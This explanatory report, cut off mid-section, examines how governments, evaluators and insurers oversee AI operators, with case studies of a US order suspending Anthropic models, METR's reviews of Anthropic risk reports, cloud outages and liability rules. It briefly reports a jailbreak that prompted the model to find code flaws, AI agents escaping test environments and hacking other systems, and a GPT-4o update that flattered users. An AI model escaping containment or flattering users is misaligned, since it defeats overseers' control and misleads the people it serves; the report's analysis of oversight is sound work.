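The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could stop a large company's product. Anthropic had just opened its Claude Fable 5 model to the public. Fable was built on Mythos 5, which was more capable at cybersecurity work. On Friday 12 June, days after Fable's release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

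The government used export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* explains that Anthropic had no way at the time to restrict access by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

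The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic examined a demonstration and found that it had identified a few minor, already known weaknesses. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious reason to play the problem down. But the government already knew something about Fable, having helped test its safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

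Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a devtake article for software developers, reports that requests failed for businesses that had built Fable into their software, and that nobody could tell them when it would return. They could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. They probably had to absorb any lost sales themselves, since Anthropic's commercial terms rule out compensation for lost profits.

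*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search its models for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

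The withdrawal of Fable is strong evidence that a government can halt a centrally hosted model within hours, but weaker evidence that large deployers are easier to oversee. A clinic with one agent lost Fable at the same moment as a company with ten thousand, because both depended on Anthropic's computers. A state can therefore stop a system at a single point even when thousands of small firms deploy it. If Fable had been an open-weight model that thousands of firms had already downloaded, a letter to Anthropic could not have recalled the copies.

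The order was also blunt. Officials were worried about foreigners and one narrow jailbreak, but every customer lost access to both models. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that requires a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. A small company might not have survived 19 days without its main product, but Anthropic could keep selling its other models while it negotiated.

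### Europe's slower powers

The European Union has the kind of statutory process that Anthropic asked for, but it moves more slowly. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Because these powers apply to the companies that provide the models, the Commission can use them without having to find the clinics that use the models.

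The first big test of the Commission's oversight may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has power over the models these companies sell but not over the tests in which the agents escaped.

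The Commission knew to ask because the companies had told the public. Even with only two companies to watch, a regulator still depends heavily on what they notice and choose to disclose.

### What outsiders could check at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its second, the August *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Few small vendors would publish anything like this. But an inspector relying on Anthropic's own records during those eleven months would probably have missed the gap too.

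Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the misalignment rating on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

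The outside reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So outsiders could check whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence and learn that some of the evidence was missing, but they couldn't check the evidence itself. The reassurance they did find will weaken as models become more capable.

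Outsiders can assess an operator's claims better when they can run their own tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about using the model, and METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the claim because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field, suggested that the model wasn't capable of doing so.

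Anthropic has since given METR much better access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools from 15 October almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This kind of access is possible at a large company, but METR could not put six people in each of five thousand clinics, and a clinic would have little to show them.

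The public has gained less from this access than METR has. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

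When an operator withholds evidence, even an accurate public statement can leave readers with the wrong impression. Anthropic's did in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

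A regulator that relies on a company's own thresholds has a similar problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic writes its own thresholds for automated research and had recently updated them.

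Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge it. A government could require evaluators to do so. The EU's powers go further than METR's agreement with Anthropic in one respect, since a company can't end them when they become inconvenient.

Having many operators lets a regulator compare them, which no amount of access to one company can replace. Suppose a company that runs booking agents for 5,000 clinics reports 10 dangerous answers per million conversations. The regulator can't easily tell whether that is careful or careless. If twenty vendors do the same work and half of them report 3 per million, the regulator can tell more easily. Economists call this yardstick competition, after a 1985 paper by Andrei Shleifer. It depends on honest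 reports from firms that do similar work, and a handful of firms could more easily agree to keep standards low.

### Stopping a company that people depend on

Regulators may hesitate to stop a company that is hard to replace. Rival vendors could take over 50 clinics within days, but nobody may have the staff or software to take over the 5,000 clinics that one agent serves. At 40 bookings a day per clinic, switching off that agent would disrupt 200,000 bookings a day, compared with 2,000 for a vendor with 50 clinics. The larger agent also hurts more people when it is faulty, so size alone should not change the decision.

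Fable was relatively easy to withdraw because it had been on sale for only a few days and its customers could go back to older models. A model that hospitals had relied on for a year, with no close substitute, would be much harder to withdraw at short notice.

Companies may take more risks if they expect a government bailout. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this hope among the things that weaken a firm's reasons to be careful. A very large operator could then behave partly like a judgment-proof one, because both expect somebody else to pay for the worst losses.

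Large companies also help write the rules. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the bill stronger than the main existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Mowshowitz also reports AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin's criticism that the bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems, as it had done with two of Anthropic's four months before the leak.

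Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the bill better, but replied by listing safety measures that had cost it money. He said Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so it does not look like an attempt to burden small rivals.

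The episode is evidence of influence more than of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Small firms lobby too, as Texas oil producers did over their bonds. But five thousand clinics are unlikely to draft a federal AI bill, and the officials who read Anthropic's draft may have few other sources with the same technical knowledge.

### Insurers as inspectors

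Insurers could inspect some of the operators that regulators never reach, since the insurers would pay for the accidents. But insurance can also make accidents more common. A firm that paid its own claims would buy the $400 precaution described earlier. If the firm instead has full insurance at a fixed price, and the insurer can't see whether it took the precaution, the firm saves $400 by skipping it and its accidents quadruple. If checking costs the insurer less than $2,600 a year, it is worth making the firm take the precaution.

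A judgment-proof firm would skip the precaution even without insurance, so insuring it doesn't change its accident rate unless the insurer checks on the firm, which can only lower the rate. Insurers can therefore do the most good where firms were already careless.

In Trout's general version of this argument, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. That requires firms to have some existing reason to take too little care, such as too few assets, a race for market share or overconfident founders. The insurer must also be able to correct the problem, which it can do by leaving part of each loss with the customer, setting each customer's premium separately, monitoring customers, refusing careless ones and investigating claims. Whether it will do these things depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer,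 and on how insurers compete.

Trout finds that insurance has the least room to improve safety when risks are small or when accidents hurt a firm's own customers, because customers who fear being hurt go elsewhere. A clinic that gives bad advice about ibuprofen loses patients whether or not it has an insurer. The case for insurance is strongest for catastrophes that hurt people who never dealt with the firm. Neither the fear of losing customers nor ordinary liability gives a firm enough reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the firm owns.

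Cyber insurance shows that insurers can collect plenty of premiums without making their customers much safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers learned to price the risk of hacking but did little to improve their customers' security. Insurers asked applicants about their defences and charged accordingly, but much of the help they paid for came after a breach, when lawyers tried to limit its cost.

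That help could even hide the cause. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often told the experts investigating a breach not to write a full report, in case a plaintiff obtained it. This left the insurer and its other customers with less to learn from. An AI vendor's lawyers would have the same reason to keep quiet about why an agent had approved ibuprofen for a man on warfarin. The anaesthetists' insurers did better because they pooled their claims files and studied them.

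After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require customers to protect logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Insurers may need a run of expensive claims before they start to inspect customers properly, and most AI insurers have not had one. Insurers that exclude AI altogether have no reason to inspect customers' AI agents.

Large operators can avoid outside insurers more easily than small ones. They can pay their own losses or use a captive, an insurer they own, which has no reason to be stricter than they are. Where states accept self-insurance, the largest robotaxi fleets could meet the legal minimum without any outside insurer examining their cars. As AI moves to larger operators, insurers may therefore oversee less of it unless the law requires outside insurance.

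Trout proposes such a law for the few companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to insure against catastrophes, and a captive insurer, which serves only its owner, would not count. Ideally they would form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. A $1 billion loss in a mutual with five equal members would cost each of them $200 million, so each would want the others to be careful. A single insurer would also have no competitors, so it would not need to charge too little or overlook bad practice to win customers.

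Trout's employer sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. The proposal would give insurers a reason to inspect the firms that can most easily go without insurance. But a mutual would belong to the developers it insures, and it would need to see how each one trains and tests its models. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep such information from other developers.

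## Do a few large operators make one failure spread further?

A large operator's mistake reaches all its customers at once, while mistakes by many small operators rarely coincide. But when small operators share a model or a cloud supplier, its failure affects them all at once. The largest technology outages of recent years began at shared suppliers and hit thousands of separate businesses on the same day.

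### Three places where a failure can start

A failure that affects many AI systems can start with their operator, with the cloud region they run in (a group of data centres in one area) or with the model. An operator might carelessly change its agent's instructions, a region might lose power, or a model might start giving false answers after an update. Trout and colleagues divide failures similarly. Their example of the first kind is a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, that could have leaked customer records from every agent built with it.

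Suppose 5,000 clinics use booking agents built on the same model. Either one company serves all the clinics, or 1,000 small vendors serve five each. Every operator has a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that injures one patient at each clinic it serves. The model's developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing an update that injures one patient at every clinic.

| What goes wrong | One company with 5,000 clinics | 1,000 vendors with five clinics each |
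|---|---|---|
| An operator makes a mistake | 5,000 injuries, one year in 100 | About 50 injuries a year, and more than 100 in fewer than one year in 500 |
| The model is faulty | 5,000 injuries, one year in 100 | 5,000 injuries, one year in 100 |
| The cloud region fails | All 5,000 agents stop | All 5,000 stop if every vendor uses that region |
| An operator goes bankrupt | 5,000 clinics need a new agent | Five clinics need a new agent |

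Operators' mistakes injure an average of 50 patients a year under either arrangement, but dividing the work among operators prevents a year in which those mistakes injure 5,000. It does not reduce the harm from a faulty model.

Bankruptcy is less clear-cut. If small vendors fail ten times as often as the large company, 100 of them will close in a typical year and 500 clinics will need a new agent. A clinic with a small vendor is therefore more likely to lose its agent, but the 900 remaining vendors could take it on. If the large company closed, 5,000 clinics would need a replacement in the same week.

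### One update, millions of computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update used 21 data fields, but the software expected 20, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, an association of insurance actuaries. The mismatch made the software read the wrong part of memory, which crashed Windows. Microsoft counted 8.5 million crashed machines. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* notes that this count included only customers who shared their crash reports, so the real number was higher.

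CrowdStrike was in the same position as a large operator because it could change its software on all its customers' machines at once. Being separate companies in unrelated industries didn't protect those customers.

The CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion, and the six airlines lost about $143 million each. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected cyber policies to cover only 10–20% of the total because many companies had large deductibles and low limits. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, put the insured loss worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. CyberCube said this could be the largest single loss in the history of cyber insurance, though the loss equalled only 3–10% of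 a year's cyber premiums.

CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is about 1% of what the largest American companies alone lost. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike for around $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had said its contract limited any payment to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such limits often do not cover.

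### A region that other regions needed

The October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, started in one region, northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies of a program were updating the network addresses of a widely used database. One copy was running late and replaced the new addresses with old ones. The other then deleted the old ones as out of date, so the database had no address and new connections to it failed.

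Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses in under three hours. By then other services had built up backlogs, including one that AWS had no established procedure for clearing, and the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours.

Customers who kept a copy of their database in another region could still use it, although it lagged behind the original. But some functions failed in every region. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, could not use one common type of login to run queries in any region, because the software checked those logins in Virginia. CyberCube's *Stress Testing the Cloud* explains that other regions depend on Virginia for tasks such as authentication and routing. A second AWS region is therefore only a partial backup.

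The AWS outage probably affected more than 2,000 large organisations and perhaps 70,000 in all, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reports that CyberCube estimated the insured loss at between $38 million and $581 million and thought the lower end more likely. A loss of $40 million spread across 70,000 organisations is about $570 each.

Insurers paid so little partly because cover for a supplier's outage usually starts only after a waiting period. Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* puts most waiting periods at 8 to 12 hours. AWS's standard remedy for downtime is a credit against the customer's bill, so customers bore most of the cost.

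### The outages of 2026

Microsoft 365, which includes email, calendars and shared files, failed around the world on 12 November 2026. Microsoft blamed a recent update, a bug that overwhelmed its servers and a shortage of server capacity, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Microsoft's preliminary report put the email outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026). The fault was in Microsoft's own service, so customers could not avoid it by moving to another region.

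Microsoft promises that email will work 99.9% of the time each month. Sunny K S (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Was Down for Hours*, explains that customers can claim a credit of 25% of the monthly fee if email works less than that, 50% if it works less than 99% of the time and 100% if it works less than 95%. An outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes is 3.3% of a 30-day month, so a clinic that paid $100 a month and had no email throughout the outage could claim $50. To claim the full $100, it would have to lose email for more than 36 hours that month.

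Estimates of the insured loss from the Microsoft outage ranged from under $100 million to $700 million (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). Many policies cover only malicious attacks, and most customers could find a way to keep working. Some insurers now sell simpler cover, such as the parametric policy for cloud outages that AIG launched with Parametrix in August (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). It pays an agreed sum when a measured event occurs, so the customer does not have to prove its losses.

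The Microsoft outage also disrupted AI systems whose models were working. Microsoft's Copilot assistant could still answer questions but lost access to emails, calendars and files. A booking agent that cannot open the clinic's calendar cannot make appointments, whichever model it runs on.

On 24 August 2026, the model company Anthropic's chatbot, its coding tool and the service that other businesses build on all failed together, with errors across several models (Kanchwala, *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*). Several Claude services went down again on 29 September (Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage*). Under Anthropic's terms, a deployer that lost a day's bookings had to bear the loss.

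Physical damage can last much longer than a software fault. Drone strikes during the Iran war hit several AWS data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and customers had to move their work elsewhere. In September AWS still could not restore its site in Bahrain or one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored* (Dalatey, 2026). Insurance policies commonly exclude losses from war.

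### The same claim five thousand times

These outages mostly cost businesses money, and the losses stopped growing once the service returned. A faulty model that keeps running could be worse, because each wrong answer can injure another person, possibly without anyone noticing. Liability policies also have no waiting period that excludes losses from the first eight hours.

CSIS reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". It describes a pool of customers exposed to the same mistake as one large customer rather than a thousand small ones. Suppose one insurer covers all 5,000 clinics, each with the earlier policy that pays $60,000 of a $100,000 award. If each clinic pays $500 a year for AI cover, the insurer collects $2.5 million a year. A model fault that injured one patient at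 every clinic would cost it $300 million, or 120 years of premiums. Signing up another 5,000 clinics would double both the premiums and the loss.

The example is extreme, because a clinic that had blocked medical questions would probably be unaffected by the fault. Deployers' precautions therefore make losses less correlated as well as less frequent, which gives an insurer a reason to require them.

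A similar fault has happened on a smaller scale. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Trout and colleagues cite this as a deliberate change that produced behaviour the developer did not want. Every application that used the updated version would have received the change.

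Published estimates of a very large loss deal mostly with the cloud. In 2017 Lloyd's of London estimated that an extreme cloud interruption would cost $15 billion to $121 billion worldwide, an estimate that the Casualty Actuarial Society now considers somewhat dated. Trout and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. They also urge modelling firms to start building AI scenarios with proper loss estimates. In the meantime, insurers are relying on exclusions and low policy limits.

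### Many firms, one algorithm

Computer scientists call widespread reliance on one system a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In 2003, security experts led by Dan Geer warned that Microsoft's dominance created this danger because one virus could attack most of the world's computers.

Researchers later studied the effects of many firms using the same algorithm to make decisions. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is about one in 10 million. If they all use the same software and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%. Each employer makes no more mistakes than before, but some qualified applicants are rejected by all ten. Derek Mobley makes a similar allegation about Workday.

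Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers can also lose when they share an algorithm. In their model, the algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own judgement and still leave the firms with worse hires overall, because they all pursue the same candidates and miss the same good ones. Each firm, deciding for itself, would still choose the algorithm.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. This is mildly encouraging for small vendors, because their own instructions and training may make their agents fail differently even on a shared model.

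Using different models does less to prevent shared failures than one might hope. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech, and found some cases that every system on the market got wrong. Improvements to individual systems rarely fixed those cases. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

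These tests cover single answers, so they don't measure how often two booking agents would injure patients in the same week. But they suggest that a market with five model companies has less variety than one would expect from five companies.

### What a large operator can afford

A large operator can also catch a sudden fault sooner because it has more logs. Suppose a model update makes one answer in 10,000 dangerous, and each clinic's agent has 40 conversations a day. The company with 5,000 clinics has about 20 dangerous answers a day in its logs and may notice within a day or two. The 1,000 small vendors, with five clinics each, have the same 20 between them, but each vendor sees one about every 50 days. Unless they share reports, the fault could last for months.

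A large operator can also release its own changes in stages. If it tries each change at 50 clinics first, and the trials catch 90% of faults, the average number of injuries from its mistakes falls from 50 a year to about five. A vendor with five clinics has too few patients for a useful trial. But large operators don't always take this precaution. CrowdStrike had millions of machines to test on but sent its update to all of them at once, and it promised staged releases only afterwards.

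Large operators do not always recover quickly. Delta took about five days to return to normal after the CrowdStrike failure, while other large airlines hit by the same update recovered sooner.

Even with staged releases, the large company has a 0.1% chance each year of injuring 5,000 patients. Their claims would total $500 million, so if the company had $200 million, each patient would get $40,000 of a $100,000 loss. A company that can easily pay ordinary claims may therefore be judgment-proof in the rare year when all its systems fail together, and it has too little financial reason to prevent such a failure. The small vendors would injure about ten times as many people on average, but insurers could easily pay a steady 50 claims a year. On these numbers, the large operator is safer for patients, provided that someone makes it carry enough insurance for the worst year.

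### When a second supplier helps

A second supplier protects best against outages. Suppose two model companies are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each company's downtime comes from a cause that stops them both, such as a shared cloud region, the overlap rises to about nine and a half hours.

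Trout and colleagues say that most application developers already keep a backup model from another company. Such a backup would have kept a deployer's agent running on 24 August, and in June when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable. A second model from the same company is a weaker backup. On 24 August several of Anthropic's models had errors at once, although Trout and colleagues expect different model families to fail in different ways.

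The vendor must also keep the backup ready by adapting its instructions to the second model, testing them, and retesting as both models change. This is a fixed cost, so the company with 5,000 clinics pays far less per clinic than the vendor with five. A small vendor could instead buy access through an intermediary that switches between models, but then the intermediary becomes another shared point of failure.

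If thousands of deployers switch to a second supplier at once, it may not have enough computing capacity for them all. Some attacks could also work against both suppliers. Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks that work on many companies' models and malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, although Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from either.

An ordinary backup model doesn't protect against wrong answers, because it takes over only when the first model stops responding. To catch wrong answers, the deployer would have to put each risky question to both models and send any disagreement to a person. Suppose each model wrongly approves a dangerous painkiller once in 1,000 questions. If the errors were independent, both would approve it only once in a million. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will approve it once in 2,000,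 so adding the second model only halves the danger. A pharmacist's list of drugs that must not be combined would probably catch more, since it doesn't depend on what either model learned.

Clinics also need a way to work without the agent. During the AWS outage, callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or error messages, so those businesses could not fall back on the phone. A receptionist with an ordinary phone line and a printed list of the day's appointments depends very little on the cloud, so a clinic that still employs one can take bookings by hand during an outage. A company that has replaced the receptionists at 5,000 clinics cannot rehire them for a day.

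## Which liability rules would leave room for small operators?

Small operators would probably have the most room if injured people could collect from the developer as well as the deployer, and if each firm had to carry insurance in proportion to how much AI it runs. Most other designs leave some victims unpaid or give large firms an advantage over small ones.

A good rule should make whoever can prevent the harm pay for it, compensate victims, and let a small firm with a safe product enter the market. These aims conflict. For example, excusing small firms from liability would make entry easy but leave some victims without compensation.

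### Developer or deployer

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the choice between developer and deployer liability. The deployer is an expert, such as a doctor who asks an AI system whether a risky treatment suits a patient.

The treatment is worth V to the doctor. For a share q of patients it is unsuitable and causes harm H, and the doctor also loses d in reputation. The AI system is reliable with probability ρ, in which case its advice is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates and its advice is right half the time, so overall the advice is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The doctor can pay k to check the advice, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money beforehand to raise ρ, but its customers can't see whether it has.

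In one of their numerical examples, with dollar amounts read in thousands, V = $4,000, H = $20,000, d = $4,000, q = 30%, k = $200 and m = 80%. Suppose ρ is 60%. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI recommends the treatment for 620, and the treatment would injure 60 of them. If the doctor checks all 620 recommendations, she catches 48 of the 60 mistakes but also discards 112 recommendations that were right by luck.

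If the doctor is liable, checking raises her average profit per recommendation from about $1,680 to $2,300, so she checks. If the developer is liable, her only loss from an injury is to her reputation. She then makes about $3,610 per recommendation without checking and $2,690 with it, so she doesn't check.

The developer has the opposite incentives. If the doctor is liable, the developer gains nothing from improving its system, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. If the developer is liable and nobody checks, each extra percentage point of reliability saves it $30 in expected damages per patient (a hundredth of qH/2). With the costs in the example, it would raise reliability from 60% to about 72%.

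The table applies their formulas to three starting levels of reliability. The total gain is what the doctor and developer together earn after paying for every injury.

| Reliability before the developer invests | Injured per 1,000 if the doctor is liable | Injured per 1,000 if the developer is liable | Total gain, doctor liable | Total gain, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 42 | $1.43 million | $1.38 million |
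| 80% | 6 | 16 | $2.04 million | $2.19 million |
| 90% | 15 | 3 | $2.36 million | $2.60 million |

At 60%, the doctor's checks are worth more than a better AI system. At 80%, her checks still leave fewer patients injured, but 56 people miss treatment that would have helped them, and developer liability is the better rule overall. Above about 89%, she stops checking even when she is liable, so deployer liability produces neither checks nor investment.

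De Chiara and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general. They find that deployer liability can be better only if it makes deployers check the AI, and that developer liability is better once the technology is accurate enough. A legislature might therefore need to change the rule as AI improves.

The clinic's booking agent answers patients directly, so nobody sees a bad reply before the patient does. In an earlier example, checking a conversation cost 50 cents and prevented at most 10 cents of damage, so by the model's logic the clinic shouldn't pay. But the model leaves out a precaution the clinic could have taken, which was to block medical questions, so there is still a case for making the clinic partly liable.

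The model also assumes that there is a single developer and that developer and deployer can always pay damages in full. De Chiara and colleagues accept that the best rule would change if either could not, and they leave the effect on entry to future work. Developer liability would probably help small deployers, who would pay a somewhat higher price for AI instead of facing a rare, ruinous claim. It would hurt small developers, who would face such claims.

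A compromise is to make the deployer liable unless it checked the AI's advice, in which case the developer pays. A careful small deployer could then protect itself, but it would have to prove that it checked, and some deployers would check only to shift the liability. The developer would also have less reason to improve its system. If checks catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer saves 80% less in damages by preventing them, and if the AI is so accurate that nobody checks, the developer is never liable.

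De Chiara and colleagues also find that, in their model, deployer liability works perfectly if customers can see how accurate each system is, because customers will then pay more for a safer one. Published test results could therefore matter as much as the choice of who is liable.

### Liability that a contract cannot shift

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) divides liability according to what went wrong and whether the system keeps changing after release. Its simplest example is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country redesigns its plates, the developer should be responsible for updating the camera. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park should bear the loss, because it controls the gate.

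Liability is harder to assign for a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, since people can feed it bad data and both the developer and the deployer can limit the damage. Kretschmer and colleagues want joint liability in such cases. They also want a duty to correct unlawful outputs quickly, which the developer could not pass to its customers by contract.

Joint liability would change the earlier case in which a software company lost everything and the patient still collected only $1.52 million of a $2 million award. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the fault on the platform and 40% on the company, and no contract can change the split. The company owes $800,000, which its $1 million insurance policy covers, and the platform owes $1.2 million. The patient collects the full award, and the company survives. If the company had no insurance, the platform would have to cover whatever the company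 couldn't pay.

Existing laws do only part of this. The EU's product liability rules protect the victim but let firms shift the loss among themselves by contract, and Colorado's ban on such contracts covers only discrimination.

The main objection is that a platform would become every customer's guarantor. It might charge small customers more, ask them for proof of insurance or refuse to serve clinics at all. Kretschmer and colleagues also warn that putting too much liability on developers may favour larger ones, which can more easily bear the legal risk, and steer development towards uses with little liability. A legislature could make a developer pay other firms' shares only when its own fault passes a threshold, as many American states do in ordinary cases. That would protect small developers, but a victim whose deployer had no money would sometimes go unpaid.

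For open models, Kretschmer and colleagues would put liability first on the deployer that adapts the model. The victim's compensation would then depend on that deployer's money or insurance.

### Insurance that grows with the business

US rules for nuclear reactors show how a legislature can scale an insurance requirement to the size of the operation. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the operator of a research reactor of up to 10 kilowatts needs $1 million of cover. Each large power reactor needs $500 million plus a share in an industry pool. Many reactors in between need $185 per kilowatt of heat output, multiplied by a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the number of people living nearby. A 50-megawatt reactor with a factor of 1.2 would need $11.1 million.

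An AI rule could base required insurance on how many people a system serves and how badly a mistake could harm them. Suppose a state required $100,000 of cover for each clinic an agent serves. A vendor with five clinics would need $500,000. A company with 5,000 clinics would need $500 million, enough to pay $100,000 to one patient at every clinic if a faulty update injured them all. A flat $5 million requirement would be a far heavier burden for a small vendor or robotaxi firm than for a large one, and it would cover only 1% of the large vendor's worst loss.

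Scaling bonds to an operator's size would still make operators show they could pay, a requirement that reduced the number of abandoned oil wells in Texas. It would also make entry cheaper than the Texas rule did, since Texas required the same blanket bond from a producer with ten wells as from one with two.

The objection is that a serious injury costs the same whether a small or a large firm causes it. If the five-clinic vendor's agent did $2 million of harm to one patient, $500,000 of cover would leave the patient $1.5 million short. The rule therefore needs a minimum high enough to cover one serious injury. That minimum need not be expensive, because premiums depend on the chance of a claim as well as its size. But if insurers go on excluding AI from ordinary policies and sell few replacements, any compulsory minimum would shut small firms out, however carefully a legislature scaled it.

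### Pools that small firms can join

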